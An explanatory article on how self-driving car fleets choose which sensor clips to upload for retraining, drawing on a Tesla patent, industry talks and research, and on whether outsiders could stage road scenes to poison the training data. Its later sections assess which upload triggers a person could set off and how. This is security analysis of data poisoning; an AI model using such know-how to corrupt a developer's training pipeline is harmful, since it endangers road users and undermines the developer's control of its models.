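# Gaming the upload triggers that select training data for self-driving cars

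## What fleet learning is and what gaming its upload rules would mean

Fleet learning means using recordings from cars already on the road to improve driving software. Software in each car keeps a small part of what the cameras and other sensors record and sends it to the developer. The developer's staff label the recordings, retrain the driving model on them and send the new model back to the cars. This cycle is called the fleet learning loop. Tesla runs one on its customers' cars, and much of the public detail about how the loop works comes from Tesla's patents, talks and disclosures.

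The loop depends on upload triggers, which are rules in the car's software that mark a stretch of sensor data to keep and send. Each upload is a clip, a short recording of camera, other sensor and vehicle data around one moment. Because anyone can put an object on or beside a public road, outsiders might be able to use these rules to influence the training data. Someone who knew or guessed a rule could arrange a road situation on purpose (a staged scene) so that passing cars record it, and hope that the next model learns from it. Whether this would work depends on much more than the trigger.

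### Why a fleet cannot send everything home

The first obstacle is the volume of data. According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a modern autonomous vehicle can produce several terabytes per driving hour, more than wireless links can continuously carry from a moving car. Compression helps, but not enough. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) puts the compressed stream from six cameras, a lidar (a laser range sensor) and a radar at 50 to 200 megabits per second, including 30 to 120 from the cameras.

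Those rates become unmanageable across a fleet. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, said that the company's cars can produce roughly 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At 30 megabits per second, an hour of video takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so the daily total would be about 60 petabytes, and Tesla's cars carry eight cameras, not six.

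Most of the data would also be useless. Elluswamy said people spend their time "driving on the highway minding their own business", and he called it a tremendous waste to collect everything and filter it afterwards. Tesla instead looks for moments such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, describe the same imbalance across the industry, with many recordings of common scenes and few of rare and dangerous ones. Developers who filter the data themselves after collection pay to store and label too much, so Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026), in *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, move the filter into the car. Tesla collects comparatively little. According to its *Data Provision Disclosure*, fleet learning clips are up to several megabytes each, and Tesla collects them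 only in certain scenarios and from owners who opt in.

### One tyre, from the road to the retrained model

The Tesla patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) illustrates the loop with the example of a tyre lying in the road. The driving model recognises such tyres poorly because its training data contains too few of them. The developer wants pictures of many kinds of tyres, such as deflated tyres, tyres half covered by snow and tyres on dusty roads.

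Engineers train a trigger classifier on a limited set of examples, perhaps a hundred or a thousand. This small model scores the car's camera images for one wanted object or situation and marks the clip if the score passes a threshold. Running it takes little computation because its input comes from an intermediate layer of the neural network that the car already uses for driving, which has already converted the pixels into more general features. The developer sends the classifier to the cars over the air, without changing the core driving software, and collection can begin within minutes.

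When a car passes a tyre, the score goes over the threshold. If the car also meets any further conditions the engineers have set, such as the time of day or the time since its last upload, it transmits the images with details such as its location, its speed and the score. Reviewers throw out the images that show no tyre, label the rest, for instance by drawing a box around the tyre, and add them to the training set. The developer trains a new model on the larger set and installs it across the fleet, which should then be better at recognising tyres.

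A patent describes what a company might do, and Tesla's cars may work differently today. But the talk and the disclosure support the basic outline, in which Tesla collects data selectively from customers' cars when certain events trigger it.

A trigger can save a clip when the driving software disagrees with the driver, not only when it detects an object. Engineers can make this comparison in shadow mode, in which the software runs without controlling the car. Tesla described the practice in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, saying that features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. Reis and colleagues write the simplest triggers as a function from the space of possible sensor data to {true, false}, which determines whether the car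 keeps the data.

### Active learning, data poisoning and a word with two meanings

Uploaded clips may be selected again before labelling, because labelling is expensive too. In active learning, a scoring rule called the acquisition function picks the unlabelled examples most worth labelling. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the developer starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. The acquisition function picks a batch from the pool, people label it, and the model trains on it. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

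Many acquisition functions measure the model's uncertainty. A common choice is entropy, H(x) = −Σ p(k) log p(k), where p(k) is the probability that the model gives to answer k for the example x. If a model classifying a traffic light gives 98 per cent to green and 1 per cent each to red and yellow, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 0.11. If it gives a third to each colour, the entropy is about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers, and the picture goes to the front of the labelling queue. An outsider's clip may have to satisfy both the upload trigger, which selects what leaves the car, and the acquisition function, which selects what people label.

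Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by influencing its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attacker who inserts or modifies training samples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker doesn't control the labels, and every example is labelled correctly. A staged scene fits this description because the tyre is real, the car films it accurately, and a careful labeller marks it as a tyre. Staging a scene requires no access to any file, unlike the more familiar methods in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle vision, which include altering the data, flipping labels and intercepting data in transit.

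A backdoor pattern is a feature that an attacker plants in training data to make the trained model err when the pattern appears again. The attacker has to place the pattern twice, first in the training data and later in front of the finished model. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control at both stages.

Research papers usually call this pattern a "trigger", which can be confused with an upload trigger. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), a trigger is a condition for recording data, and a "trigger engine" in the car evaluates it. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), also about driving, a trigger is a set of paths driven by nearby cars that makes a poisoned model behave unsafely. Zhi and colleagues use the word for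 the planted pattern even though they write about selection. Here "trigger" always refers to upload rules.

### Five conditions that must all hold

For a staged scene to change how cars drive, each of the following has to come true:

1. The outsider learns or guesses the upload rule.
2. A staged scene sets it off.
3. The clip survives review and enters the training set.
4. The clip, or a group of similar clips, gets enough weight in training to matter.
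5. Retraining changes the model's behaviour in the direction the outsider intended.

An attempt to game the upload triggers fails if any step fails. The first difficulty is knowing what the triggers are. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) treats a car's AI components as probably proprietary, so an attacker would have to work without seeing inside them. But companies publicly name some of the things they look for, which makes the triggers easier to guess.

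Elluswamy remarked that the most valuable scenes cannot be staged, because they involve heavy traffic and many road users and can be dangerous. He was explaining why a developer needs a large fleet, but an outsider trying to stage such scenes would face the same practical problem. The problem hardly applies to a single stationary object.

In the tyre example, reviewers only check whether the picture shows a tyre, so a staged tyre passes. To notice the staging, someone would have to ask, for example, why so many clips show the same tyre in the same place.

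The developer wants genuine, correctly labelled pictures of tyres, and a few more will probably make the model slightly better at recognising them. Because each clip is accurate on its own, an outsider who wants to cause harm has to rely on how often something appears in the training data, or on what appears next to it.

### Three different aims

One aim of gaming an upload rule is to make one kind of scene over-represented among the uploads. This depends on the selection rate, the fraction of each kind of example that the rule picks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scene makes up one in a million of the moments a fleet encounters, and that the rule picks half of those moments but only one in ten thousand of all others. The scene then makes up about 0.5 per cent of uploads, some 5,000 times its share of the moments encountered. Engineers want this magnification for rare hazards, but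 it becomes a problem when an outsider chooses what to magnify. Reis and colleagues warn that an unbalanced dataset can lower a model's performance, and that many near-identical examples encourage overfitting, in which a model fits the examples it has seen and performs worse on new ones.

Another aim is to teach the model a false association. A harmless feature repeatedly appears alongside the thing the model has to recognise, and the model comes to treat that feature as evidence. This coincidence matters more than the number of scenes. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) produced such an association between billboard pictures and traffic-light colours in a simulated town, with every label correct. Developers know the general hazard well, and Elluswamy listed spurious correlations among the main difficulties of training one network to go from camera images to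 steering and braking.

The third possibility is to waste the developer's collection and labelling effort. This is much easier for the outsider, because the scene only has to trigger uploads that take people or machines time to process, and the model need not change at all. It counts as data poisoning only if it affects what the model learns, which could happen indirectly. For example, if a rule limits how often each car may upload, a staged scene can use up the slot that a real hazard would have filled an hour later.

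All of these differ from fooling a car on the spot, which researchers call evasion. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a pattern of black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle and swerve, brake or collide. The stripes don't change the model, so the car judges distance as it did before once they are removed, and cars elsewhere are unaffected. Poisoning changes the model through retraining, so its effects could reach every car that installs the update, weeks or months after the scene has gone.

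A scene that fools a car may also be strange enough to trigger an upload. The upload would probably help the developer, since *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* counts adversarial road markings among the cases most important for safety and most lacking in training sets.

### Which conditions researchers have tested

Experiments have tested parts of this chain. On selection, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) reported reliable control over which examples an active learner asks people to label, and Zhi and colleagues later built images that an acquisition function would favour. Both studies used data already in the pool, so they offer only indirect evidence about upload triggers. Patel and colleagues tested weight and direction by varying the number of altered traffic lights and measuring the effect of retraining. Their simulated car recorded the lights it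 came near, without an upload trigger.

These experiments mostly assume the other conditions. Zhi and colleagues give the attacker the model's architecture and parameters, so they don't test whether an attacker could obtain them. Patel and colleagues assume an honest labeller and include no reviewer who might notice that a billboard changes with the lights. No published experiment follows a staged scene from the road through an upload trigger, review and retraining to a changed driving model.

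There is no public report of a malicious case either, as of December 2026. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* reviewed the subject in 2024 and found no known poisoning incidents in the media or in earlier research. It graded attacks on four levels, from a weakness shown on an unrelated task to one affecting a car on the road. Nearly all the poisoning studies it listed were at the second level, where the attack is shown on a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs, but not on a vehicle. One study showed an attack on a small test vehicle.

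There may be no known cases partly because such attacks are hard to carry out. The same review argues that ordinary poisoning hurts a model's performance so much that the model is unlikely to reach production, while a backdoor is easier to overlook because the model performs well until it encounters the pattern that activates the backdoor. But cases could also go unreported, since a staged clip would look like any other and a developer that found some in its training set would have little reason to announce it.

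## How a car decides which clips to upload

An upload trigger has to pick out a few useful seconds while the car is driving. Engineers usually also want to see what led up to an event, so the car has to keep its latest recordings briefly even when nothing has happened. At the carmaker Rivian, a trigger saves all the sensor data from before and after the event, and the car then tags, compresses and uploads it. James Philbin, who leads Rivian's work on autonomy, explained this in December 2025, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*.

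Some triggers respond to a particular object, some to signs that the driving model is performing poorly, and some to something the car or driver has just done, such as braking hard. All of them produce false alarms, and someone might deliberately stage the kind of scene that sets off a trigger by accident.

### Detecting a rare object

The most detailed public account of an upload trigger is the Tesla patent that the tyre example comes from. The European Patent Office granted it in May 2025 and the US patent office granted its version in November 2026, but both are based on a September 2018 filing.

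To train the tyre classifier, engineers run their small set of example pictures, along with some that contain no tyre, through a copy of the driving network. They read off the numbers that one of its intermediate layers produces and train the classifier on those numbers. Karpathy suggests a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of points, or a small neural network. If the layer produces 1,024 numbers, the finished classifier can be as simple as 1,024 weights and one added constant, the bias. The score is

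s = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers from the layer, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The car marks the clip if s is greater than a threshold θ. With invented figures and only two numbers, h = (0.9, 0.2), w = (1.0, −0.5) and b = −0.1 give s = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. In one of Karpathy's examples the scores run from −1 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so 0.7 would be enough.

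The intermediate layer holds details that the final output leaves out. The best layer depends on the object, so engineers can train classifiers on several layers and weigh accuracy against the computation required. Because each classifier relies on the network's intermediate layers, it is tied to one version of the driving network. In the patent, old classifiers can expire and be replaced when Tesla installs a new network, so a rule an outsider had worked out might stop working after the next update.

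A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. It can swap them on a schedule or based on its location. For example, if the map shows a tunnel exit ahead, the car runs its tunnel-exit classifier.

Tyres lie in the road so rarely that even a very good classifier will upload many clips without one. Suppose a tyre appears in one moment in a million and the classifier catches every one. If it also wrongly marks one in a million of the other moments, half of its uploads will contain no tyre. It will probably mistake other dark, round things for tyres in the road, such as manhole covers or the spare wheel on the back of a passing car. Karpathy accepts that some uploads will be wrong, since reviewers can discard them quickly. A car can also send clips that score below −0.5, which the classifier strongly rates as containing no tyre, because a model also learns from counterexamples.

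The US version is narrower. Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train its AI* reproduces its first claim, under which the trigger classifier runs only after the driving network's intermediate result indicates that the network "cannot make a predetermined classification". A tyre that the network recognised easily would therefore not lead to an upload. The European claims don't include this check, so any tyre with a high enough score would trigger an upload.

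### Time limits and the location rule

Engineers can add conditions to a classifier and combine them with AND and OR. For example, they might want clips of tunnels only at dawn and dusk, or only clips from a certain type of road, in certain weather, or just after the driver has switched off an automated driving feature. Other conditions help avoid duplicates. Karpathy gives the example of a trigger that captures data at most once every 30 minutes and only after the car has been driving for at least 20. Such a trigger could capture data at most four times on a two-hour drive and not at all on a 15-minute trip. Another condition keeps only the highest-scoring data from the same location within the last 10 minutes.

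The time limits apply to each car separately. They stop a car in a traffic jam from sending repeated clips of the same abandoned tyre, but a thousand cars that each pass the tyre once could all send a clip of it.

The patent also has a location rule that can increase uploads from one place. When enough cars close to each other have sent data for the same classifier, the server infers that something of interest is nearby, such as an obstruction on a slip road. Karpathy mentions 1, 3, 10 or 20 cars as possible numbers. The server then tells other cars to run the same classifier when they approach. It can also tell every car within a certain distance to send its data even if the score is below the threshold. The reason is that a classifier trained on so few examples may miss an object from some angles, and pictures from those angles are especially useful for training.

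The location rule could greatly increase the number of uploads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand cars pass an object in a day and the classifier marks it for one car in five. Without the rule there would be 200 uploads. If the server applies the rule after ten uploads, it will do so after about 50 cars, and the remaining 950 will all send data, for a total of about 960. (This ignores the time limits.) The extra pictures are welcome if the obstruction is real. If the scene is staged, however, the outsider would only need to set off the trigger a few times before the server requested the rest. The developer could at least see that all the clips came from one place.

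A patent does not prove that Tesla uses any of this. The option of sending data that scores below the threshold appears only in the patent's description. The European claims, which define what the patent protects, cover running a classifier near a location sent by the server, but they still require a score above the threshold. The patent is the only known evidence for the time limits and the location rule.

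There is better evidence that Tesla has used the basic method. In a talk in February 2020, Karpathy described how the company's driving software had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts that engineers noticed, among other things, that the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered. They trained a detector for such signs on pictures they already had and sent it to the fleet with instructions to return similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to improve the model.

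### When the model is unsure

The flickering boxes showed that the network was unsure whether it was seeing a sign. A trigger can look for uncertainty directly, without anyone having to know which object causes it. The input is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. One way to turn these into a single number is entropy, the measure that active learning often uses. The car marks the clip when the entropy rises above a threshold. Another measure is the margin,

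M(x) = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest. A small margin means that the model can hardly choose between its two best answers, so here the car marks the clip when the value falls below a threshold.

The two measures can lead to different choices of clip. Suppose a model has to decide whether something in the road is a plastic bag, a rock or an animal. If it gives them probabilities of 50, 48 and 2 per cent, the margin is 0.02 and the entropy is about 0.78. If it gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent, both are higher, at 0.40 and about 0.95. A margin rule would select the first clip because its margin is smaller, and an entropy rule would select the second because its entropy is higher.

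Typical false alarms come from glare, heavy rain or a dirty lens, which can make the model's predictions uncertain on an ordinary road. Some objects are also impossible to identify, such as a dark shape too far away for the camera to resolve, and collecting more clips of them may not help. Uncertainty triggers also miss confident mistakes. If the model assigns a 98 per cent probability to a tyre being a shadow, the prediction's entropy is low and the car doesn't upload the clip.

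Researchers have proposed more elaborate rules that combine uncertainty with danger. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a group of models to predict what will happen next and calculate a value that they call fear:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the models' average uncertainty, and β sets how much each counts. When F exceeds a threshold τ, the system hands control to an expert (a person or another program) and records the expert's actions as training data.

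The threshold itself changes with the situation. The system compares the state it predicted with the state it then observed and takes the distance between them, C = ‖ŝ − s‖, as a measure of novelty. The threshold is then

τ = τmax − ρ(C)(τmax − τmin)

where ρ converts recent novelty to a scale that, for this example, runs from 0 to 1. If τmin is 0.4 and τmax is 0.8 (invented figures), the threshold is 0.8 on a completely familiar road and 0.4 in a completely unfamiliar one. Strange surroundings therefore make a recording more likely even when the predicted danger is the same. This would be a useful property in a fleet, but it would also favour anything that someone had made strange on purpose. Hu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on logged driving scenarios and on a mobile robot, so their results don't show how any carmaker collects data.

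### When models or sensors disagree

The average uncertainty in that method can be high even if all the models predict the same thing, because it only measures how unsure each model is about its own prediction. A disagreement score compares the predictions with one another. If K models each estimate the distance to the car ahead, one possible score is the variance of their estimates:

D = (1/K) Σ (yₖ − ȳ)²

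where yₖ is the estimate from model k and ȳ is the average. Estimates of 29, 30 and 31 metres give a score of about 0.67, while 15, 30 and 45 metres give 150. The car marks the clip when the score passes a threshold.

With two different sensors, the rule also has to allow for how accurate each one normally is:

D = |z₁ − z₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two measurements, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their usual errors. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car as 42 metres and the radar measures it as 35. With usual errors of 3 metres for the camera and half a metre for the radar, the score is 2.3, which is unusual enough to be interesting. If the camera's usual error at that distance were 8 metres, the score would be about 0.9, and the same 7-metre gap would mean very little.

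TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla's triggers checked for inconsistencies between different cameras and between the cameras and the radar. Tesla also ran a new network in shadow mode and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour.

Many disagreements come from a known weakness of one sensor. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on HackMD about a talk by Karpathy, describes how a manhole cover could return a stronger radar signal than the car ahead, and how bridges led the radar to report obstacles that were not there. The cameras had made no mistake, so the clips would teach a camera-based model little. Cameras can also disagree with each other when they are poorly aligned or when something blocks only one of them. If every model in a comparison has learned the same error, they will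 agree and the trigger will miss it.

The design of newer cars limits some of these comparisons. Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar by 2021. Rivian keeps its radar and is adding lidar, but its network combines the data from all the sensors early. A trigger may therefore have no separate camera and radar outputs to compare unless engineers add them.

### When the driver does something else

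In shadow mode, the car can compare the path that the software planned with the one that the driver took. A simple measure is the average distance between them:

Δ = (1/T) Σ ‖p(t) − q(t)‖

where p(t) is the planned position at moment t, q(t) is the actual position, and T is the number of moments compared. If the car compares ten positions over five seconds and the driver was 1.5 metres to one side of the plan for four of them, the average is 0.6 metres. A brief swerve has little effect on an average, so engineers might use the largest distance instead, which in this case is 1.5 metres.

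Philbin said that Rivian uses triggers to detect differences between the path a human drove and the paths its model predicted, because they may show where the model needs to improve. Many of these differences are false alarms. Philbin showed several ways for a car to handle a stop sign, called the one in which it slows down and rolls through without stopping the most humanlike, and added that a lot of Rivian's data is like that, according to Coconote. If the model plans a proper stop and the driver rolls through, the paths differ even though the model is right. A driver who turns off to buy petrol also produces a difference, though neither the driver nor the model has made a mistake.

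A related trigger checks predictions about the whole scene, including what other road users will do. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, listed "constantly evaluating what the model predicted versus what actually happened" among Tesla's ways of collecting data. This can catch a car ahead that suddenly spins out, even if the driver and the software would both have braked. Any harmless surprise will also set it off, perhaps a car that signals left but goes straight on.

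Shadow mode requires a person to be driving. When the software is driving, a trigger can fire when the driver takes over by braking, steering or switching the system off. This is simple to compute because the rule only has to detect a change from software to human control. Tesla's patent lists a recent switch-off as a possible condition for collecting data, and specifically claims it.

A takeover alone does not show why the driver intervened. The software may have been about to hit something, but the driver may also have wanted to take another route or been nervous. How often people take over also depends on who is driving. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, suggests this as one possible explanation for worse figures in a crowdsourced record of Tesla's automated driving. Tesla had given a free trial to about 1.5 million cars, and if new users took over more often, the figures would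 have fallen even with unchanged software. A takeover trigger would have the same problem, because a large group of new users could produce many clips that reflected the users more than the software.

### Hard braking

A braking trigger needs only the car's speed, which makes it one of the cheapest to run. The car calculates how quickly it is slowing down and marks the clip if the result passes a threshold:

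(v(t − Δt) − v(t)) / Δt > a

where v is the speed, Δt is a short interval and a is the threshold. A car that slows from 20 to 12 metres per second in two seconds has a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Elluswamy mentioned about that much in his October 2025 talk, when a Tesla braked for a car spinning out of control on the motorway, and said it was "not a light amount of braking".

Many hard stops happen in ordinary scenes, such as when a driver brakes late for a red light or follows too closely. The car's automatic emergency braking can also react to something harmless, as it did with manhole covers, according to the notes on Tesla's radar. The cause of the braking may not be visible in the clip. A braking rule is therefore better at finding moments that deserve a closer look than at finding a particular kind of scene, and engineers can combine it with other rules. Karpathy lists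 braking and sharp steering among the conditions that can determine whether a trigger classifier runs.

Carmakers already measure these events across their fleets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, reports that cars using its supervised driving system had 74 to 84 per cent fewer emergency braking activations and 83 to 95 per cent fewer cases of harsh acceleration than cars driven manually. This does not show that such events trigger uploads, but if they did, manual driving would provide far more clips per mile than the automated system.

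### From 221 triggers to automated critics

By 2021, Tesla was using 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. TechTalks reports that the work took four months and that some triggers looked for situations such as cars entering or leaving a tunnel or carrying objects on the roof. The team repeated the loop seven times, using the triggers to find the errors that each new network made in shadow mode.

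The resulting dataset had one million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours of driving. Tesla's fleet now produces more than that in one minute, at Elluswamy's figure of 500 years a day. An equal split would have been about 4,500 videos per trigger, although the real numbers must have varied a great deal.

Someone at the 2021 talk asked whether software could generate the triggers. Karpathy doubted it. He said that general rules would miss the particular ways the model failed, and that a person had to realise that something like a tunnel exit would be difficult. Some researchers have since tried to automate the work. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, for example, uses language models to produce the triggers.

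Tesla's own methods had changed less by October 2025, at least in outline. Elluswamy said that the company collects data with explicit triggers, with small neural networks that target specific scenarios, and by comparing predictions with what happened. The small networks sound much like the trigger classifiers in the patent, though he did not say how they work. The driving model, however, had changed. A single network now drives the car, and it no longer has to identify every object explicitly. It can still do so when engineers need it to, so triggers based on objects could still be used. Elluswamy said that Tesla also uses this approach to build the sets of scenes it tests its models on, so the same rules can affect both what a model learns and how engineers judge it.

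Rivian has described a similar system in more detail. Its Autonomy Data Recorder runs triggers on anything the car's model of its surroundings can represent, including jaywalking pedestrians, drivers running red lights and large animals in the road. Engineers can send new triggers without waiting for the next software update, and the cars start collecting at once. The cars never upload most ordinary driving. According to Coconote, Rivian also runs new software in the background of customers' cars, a form of shadow mode it calls "apprentice mode", but Philbin presented this as a way to test a release before switching it on, not to collect clips. Rivian says in its summary of the event that cars tag the clips before sending them and that its cloud system then organises and labels them automatically.

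Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does more of the selection after the drive. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI model called the Critic, which goes through driving logs and flags scenes that are interesting or in which the car drove badly. Waymo then generates better ways to handle those scenes and trains on them instead of copying the original driving. Because no one is at the wheel of these taxis, there are no takeovers or differences from a human driver to use as signals, so the Critic has to evaluate the driving directly.

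By August 2026, Waymo was also using feedback from riders and communities, alongside the Critic, to find places where the driving could improve, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Neither post explains what the cars keep or discard before the Critic examines the logs. For the Critic to flag a staged scene, the scene would probably have to make the car drive badly or do something unusual. A rare object alone might not be enough.

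In 2022 Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, said it had an archive of about 200 petabytes of driving data and could search it in ordinary language, with thousands of results in seconds. A clip in the archive can sit unused until an engineer searches for something it contains. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) introduced two tools, Meteor and Genario, that help find rare failures and turn them into targeted training.

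The company also collects data from customers' cars. Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports that eight million cars sent back data from more than 32 billion miles in 2025, or about 4,000 miles each. But Mobileye uses this data to build maps, so the mileage is weak evidence of how many video clips it collects for training.

The chipmaker Nvidia sells tools for developing driving models. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development* describes choosing useful recordings from fleets and generating synthetic scenes so that the training data covers rare events. A developer that can generate a convincing scene of a tyre in the snow has less need to wait for a car to record one.

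## What outsiders can learn about the rules and set off on the road

To stage a useful scene, an outsider would need to know roughly what the developer is currently collecting. Anyone can learn a fair amount about the kinds of scene carmakers look for, but hardly anything about the thresholds in use today. Knowing a rule helps only if someone beside the road or in another car can trigger it.

### Where knowledge of the triggers comes from

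Legal disclosures reveal the least. Tesla's data disclosure lists collisions, software failures and service requests as events that can make a car generate data, and it confirms that fleet learning clips exist, but it doesn't name any scenes that Tesla wants for training. Owners can request the data their cars have generated, which might give them some idea of what the cars sent. But Tesla can demand a confidentiality agreement before sharing trade secrets, and it forbids anyone who receives an owner's data from using it to reverse engineer Tesla's features.

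Owners can also notice when their cars upload a lot. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reported in November 2017 that Tesla had begun uploading significant amounts of data from its newer cars that May, and that several owners had since seen another clear rise. Electrek called the evidence anecdotal. Owners can tell that the car sent something, but not what it sent or why. If the car waits for a Wi-Fi connection, the upload may come hours after the scene it recorded.

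Talks and patents are more informative because they describe kinds of trigger. Besides tyres and tunnel exits, Karpathy's patent mentions animals, shopping trolleys, cobbled streets, bicycles carried on cars and tree branches that reach into the road. Tesla may never have looked for some of these.

Other patents describe what happens after a trigger has marked a clip. USPTO's *US 12,394,262 B2* (2025) covers a system in which the operator of an autonomous fleet sends its cars triggers and priorities for transmitting the data, and each car checks whether those priorities satisfy a threshold. A staged scene could therefore set off a trigger but still have its data wait behind more urgent data. Someone who read the patent would know to expect priorities but not which scenes rank highest.

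People can also guess at triggers from the mistakes cars make in public. In its summary of Karpathy's 2021 talk, Dynamically Typed light-heartedly wondered whether Tesla's 222nd trigger might look for "inactive traffic lights on the back of a moving truck". Developers have good reason to collect more examples of whatever their software gets wrong, so a widely shared video of a failure is a decent clue to what a trigger looks for.

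Occasionally a company publishes the whole rule. Liu, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services*, describe how Google detected hard braking using the phones of people navigating with Google Maps. They give the upload trigger's formula, its exact threshold and how many seconds of data the phone keeps before and after the event. The phones sent motion data for road safety research, not video for training a driving model, so the paper doesn't reveal any carmaker's rules.

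The best-known open-source driving software is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that owners can add to many ordinary cars. Anyone can read its code, but it seems to have less of a rule for choosing what to upload. It records each drive in one-minute segments and uploads driving data by default, including versions of the logs and video small enough for a slow connection. With a newer option called Firehose Mode, the device uploads as much as it can whenever it has power and an unmetered connection. A scene doesn't have to be unusual to be uploaded. The company can choose what to train on later, on its own servers, using code that outsiders can't read.

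The company also publishes some of what it collects in *comma 1M*, a dataset of one-minute recordings from users' cars, with video of the road and an estimate of the car's position. Someone could check whether it includes a particular street. A match would show that the company had kept a recording from there, but not why, or whether any model had trained on it.

Outsiders can learn the most by reading the software from a car they own, because it can contain the actual requests for data. In 2017 Electrek reported findings by a Tesla owner known online as verygreen. The findings suggested that the car's network could recognise construction zones and that Tesla was using its fleet to identify and categorise obstacles and unusual cases. In 2022 a researcher known as Green told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, about more than 900 numbered Autopilot campaigns, each a request to the cars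 for a certain kind of data.

The count is much higher than the 221 triggers in Karpathy's talk a year earlier, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Tesla could use one trigger in several campaigns, and a number above 900 doesn't mean 900 campaigns were running at once.

A 2017 post on an owners' forum shows that someone with this kind of access can know a trigger's name and test it on the road without knowing what it measures. The writer had noticed that their Tesla was no longer collecting pictures, and found that the collection period had lasted only 23 hours. They set the clock back and went for another drive, which set off only a few triggers for roads that slope up or down. Many of the "slope up" pictures also showed a downward slope, so the writer couldn't work out how the network had decided between the two. Other members suggested that the sensitivity might be wrong,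 or that the car took a picture when its camera images didn't match its map.

These cases involve earlier versions of Tesla's system, which has changed a great deal since. Outsiders' knowledge of the triggers can also go out of date quickly because, according to Dynamically Typed, Tesla's engineers were already adjusting them in 2021 after each new network.

### What a person can set off

Suppose that an outsider does know the rule. Whether they can use it depends on the type of trigger.

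| Trigger | Who controls the input | Knowledge of the model needed | What the clip would show | Whose action sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare object | Anyone who can place or carry the object | Little, if the object is a typical example | The object, recorded accurately | The person who put it there |
| Uncertainty | Partly whoever arranges the scene, but the model determines the response | A lot | A scene that may look ordinary to a person | Nobody's directly |
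| Disagreement between models or sensors | Partly whoever arranges the scene, but two or more systems determine the response | A lot, and about each system | Often nothing visibly wrong | Nobody's directly |
| Driver departs from the software's plan | The driver of the recording car | Some, about what the software would do | A manoeuvre, perhaps without a visible reason | The driver's |
| Takeover | The driver of the recording car | None | The moments around the switch to manual driving | The driver's |
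| Hard braking | The driver or the car's emergency braking, though others can provoke it | None for a human driver | A sudden stop, perhaps without its cause | The driver's or the car's |

Object triggers are the easiest for an outsider to set off. Engineers train the classifier to recognise real objects such as tyres, so a person with a real tyre doesn't need to know the classifier's weights. Under the narrower US version of Tesla's patent, however, the outsider would also have to guess which situations the driving network handles poorly.

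The same difficulty is worse for uncertainty triggers. A person at the roadside can't see the probabilities the model assigns, and what confuses people may not confuse the model. They could try one odd scene after another, but would need a car running the right software version to find out whether any of them worked. Someone with a copy of the model could search for images that make it unsure, though those images often don't have the same effect on a different model.

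To set off a disagreement trigger, a scene has to affect two systems differently. An outsider could try to exploit a known weakness of one sensor, such as radar's response to manhole covers, though that example could work only on cars that still compare radar with cameras.

Car owners have the most control over the remaining triggers, because these respond to driving. An owner can brake hard on an empty road or switch off the driving software at any time, without knowing anything about the model. But the clips would all come from the same car, and the developer could notice that if it kept a record of which car sent each clip. Karpathy's patent allows for anonymising any identifying information that comes with the data. Anonymising protects owners' privacy, but it could also make a series of clips from one car harder to spot, depending on how Tesla does it.

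People outside the car can only give its driver a reason to react. Some drivers will brake late and hard, but others will see the scene early and slow down gently or change lanes, which won't set off a braking trigger. A scene that reliably makes people brake hard is also likely to cause a crash eventually. A stationary object beside the road, however, can set off an object trigger even if no one reacts to it.

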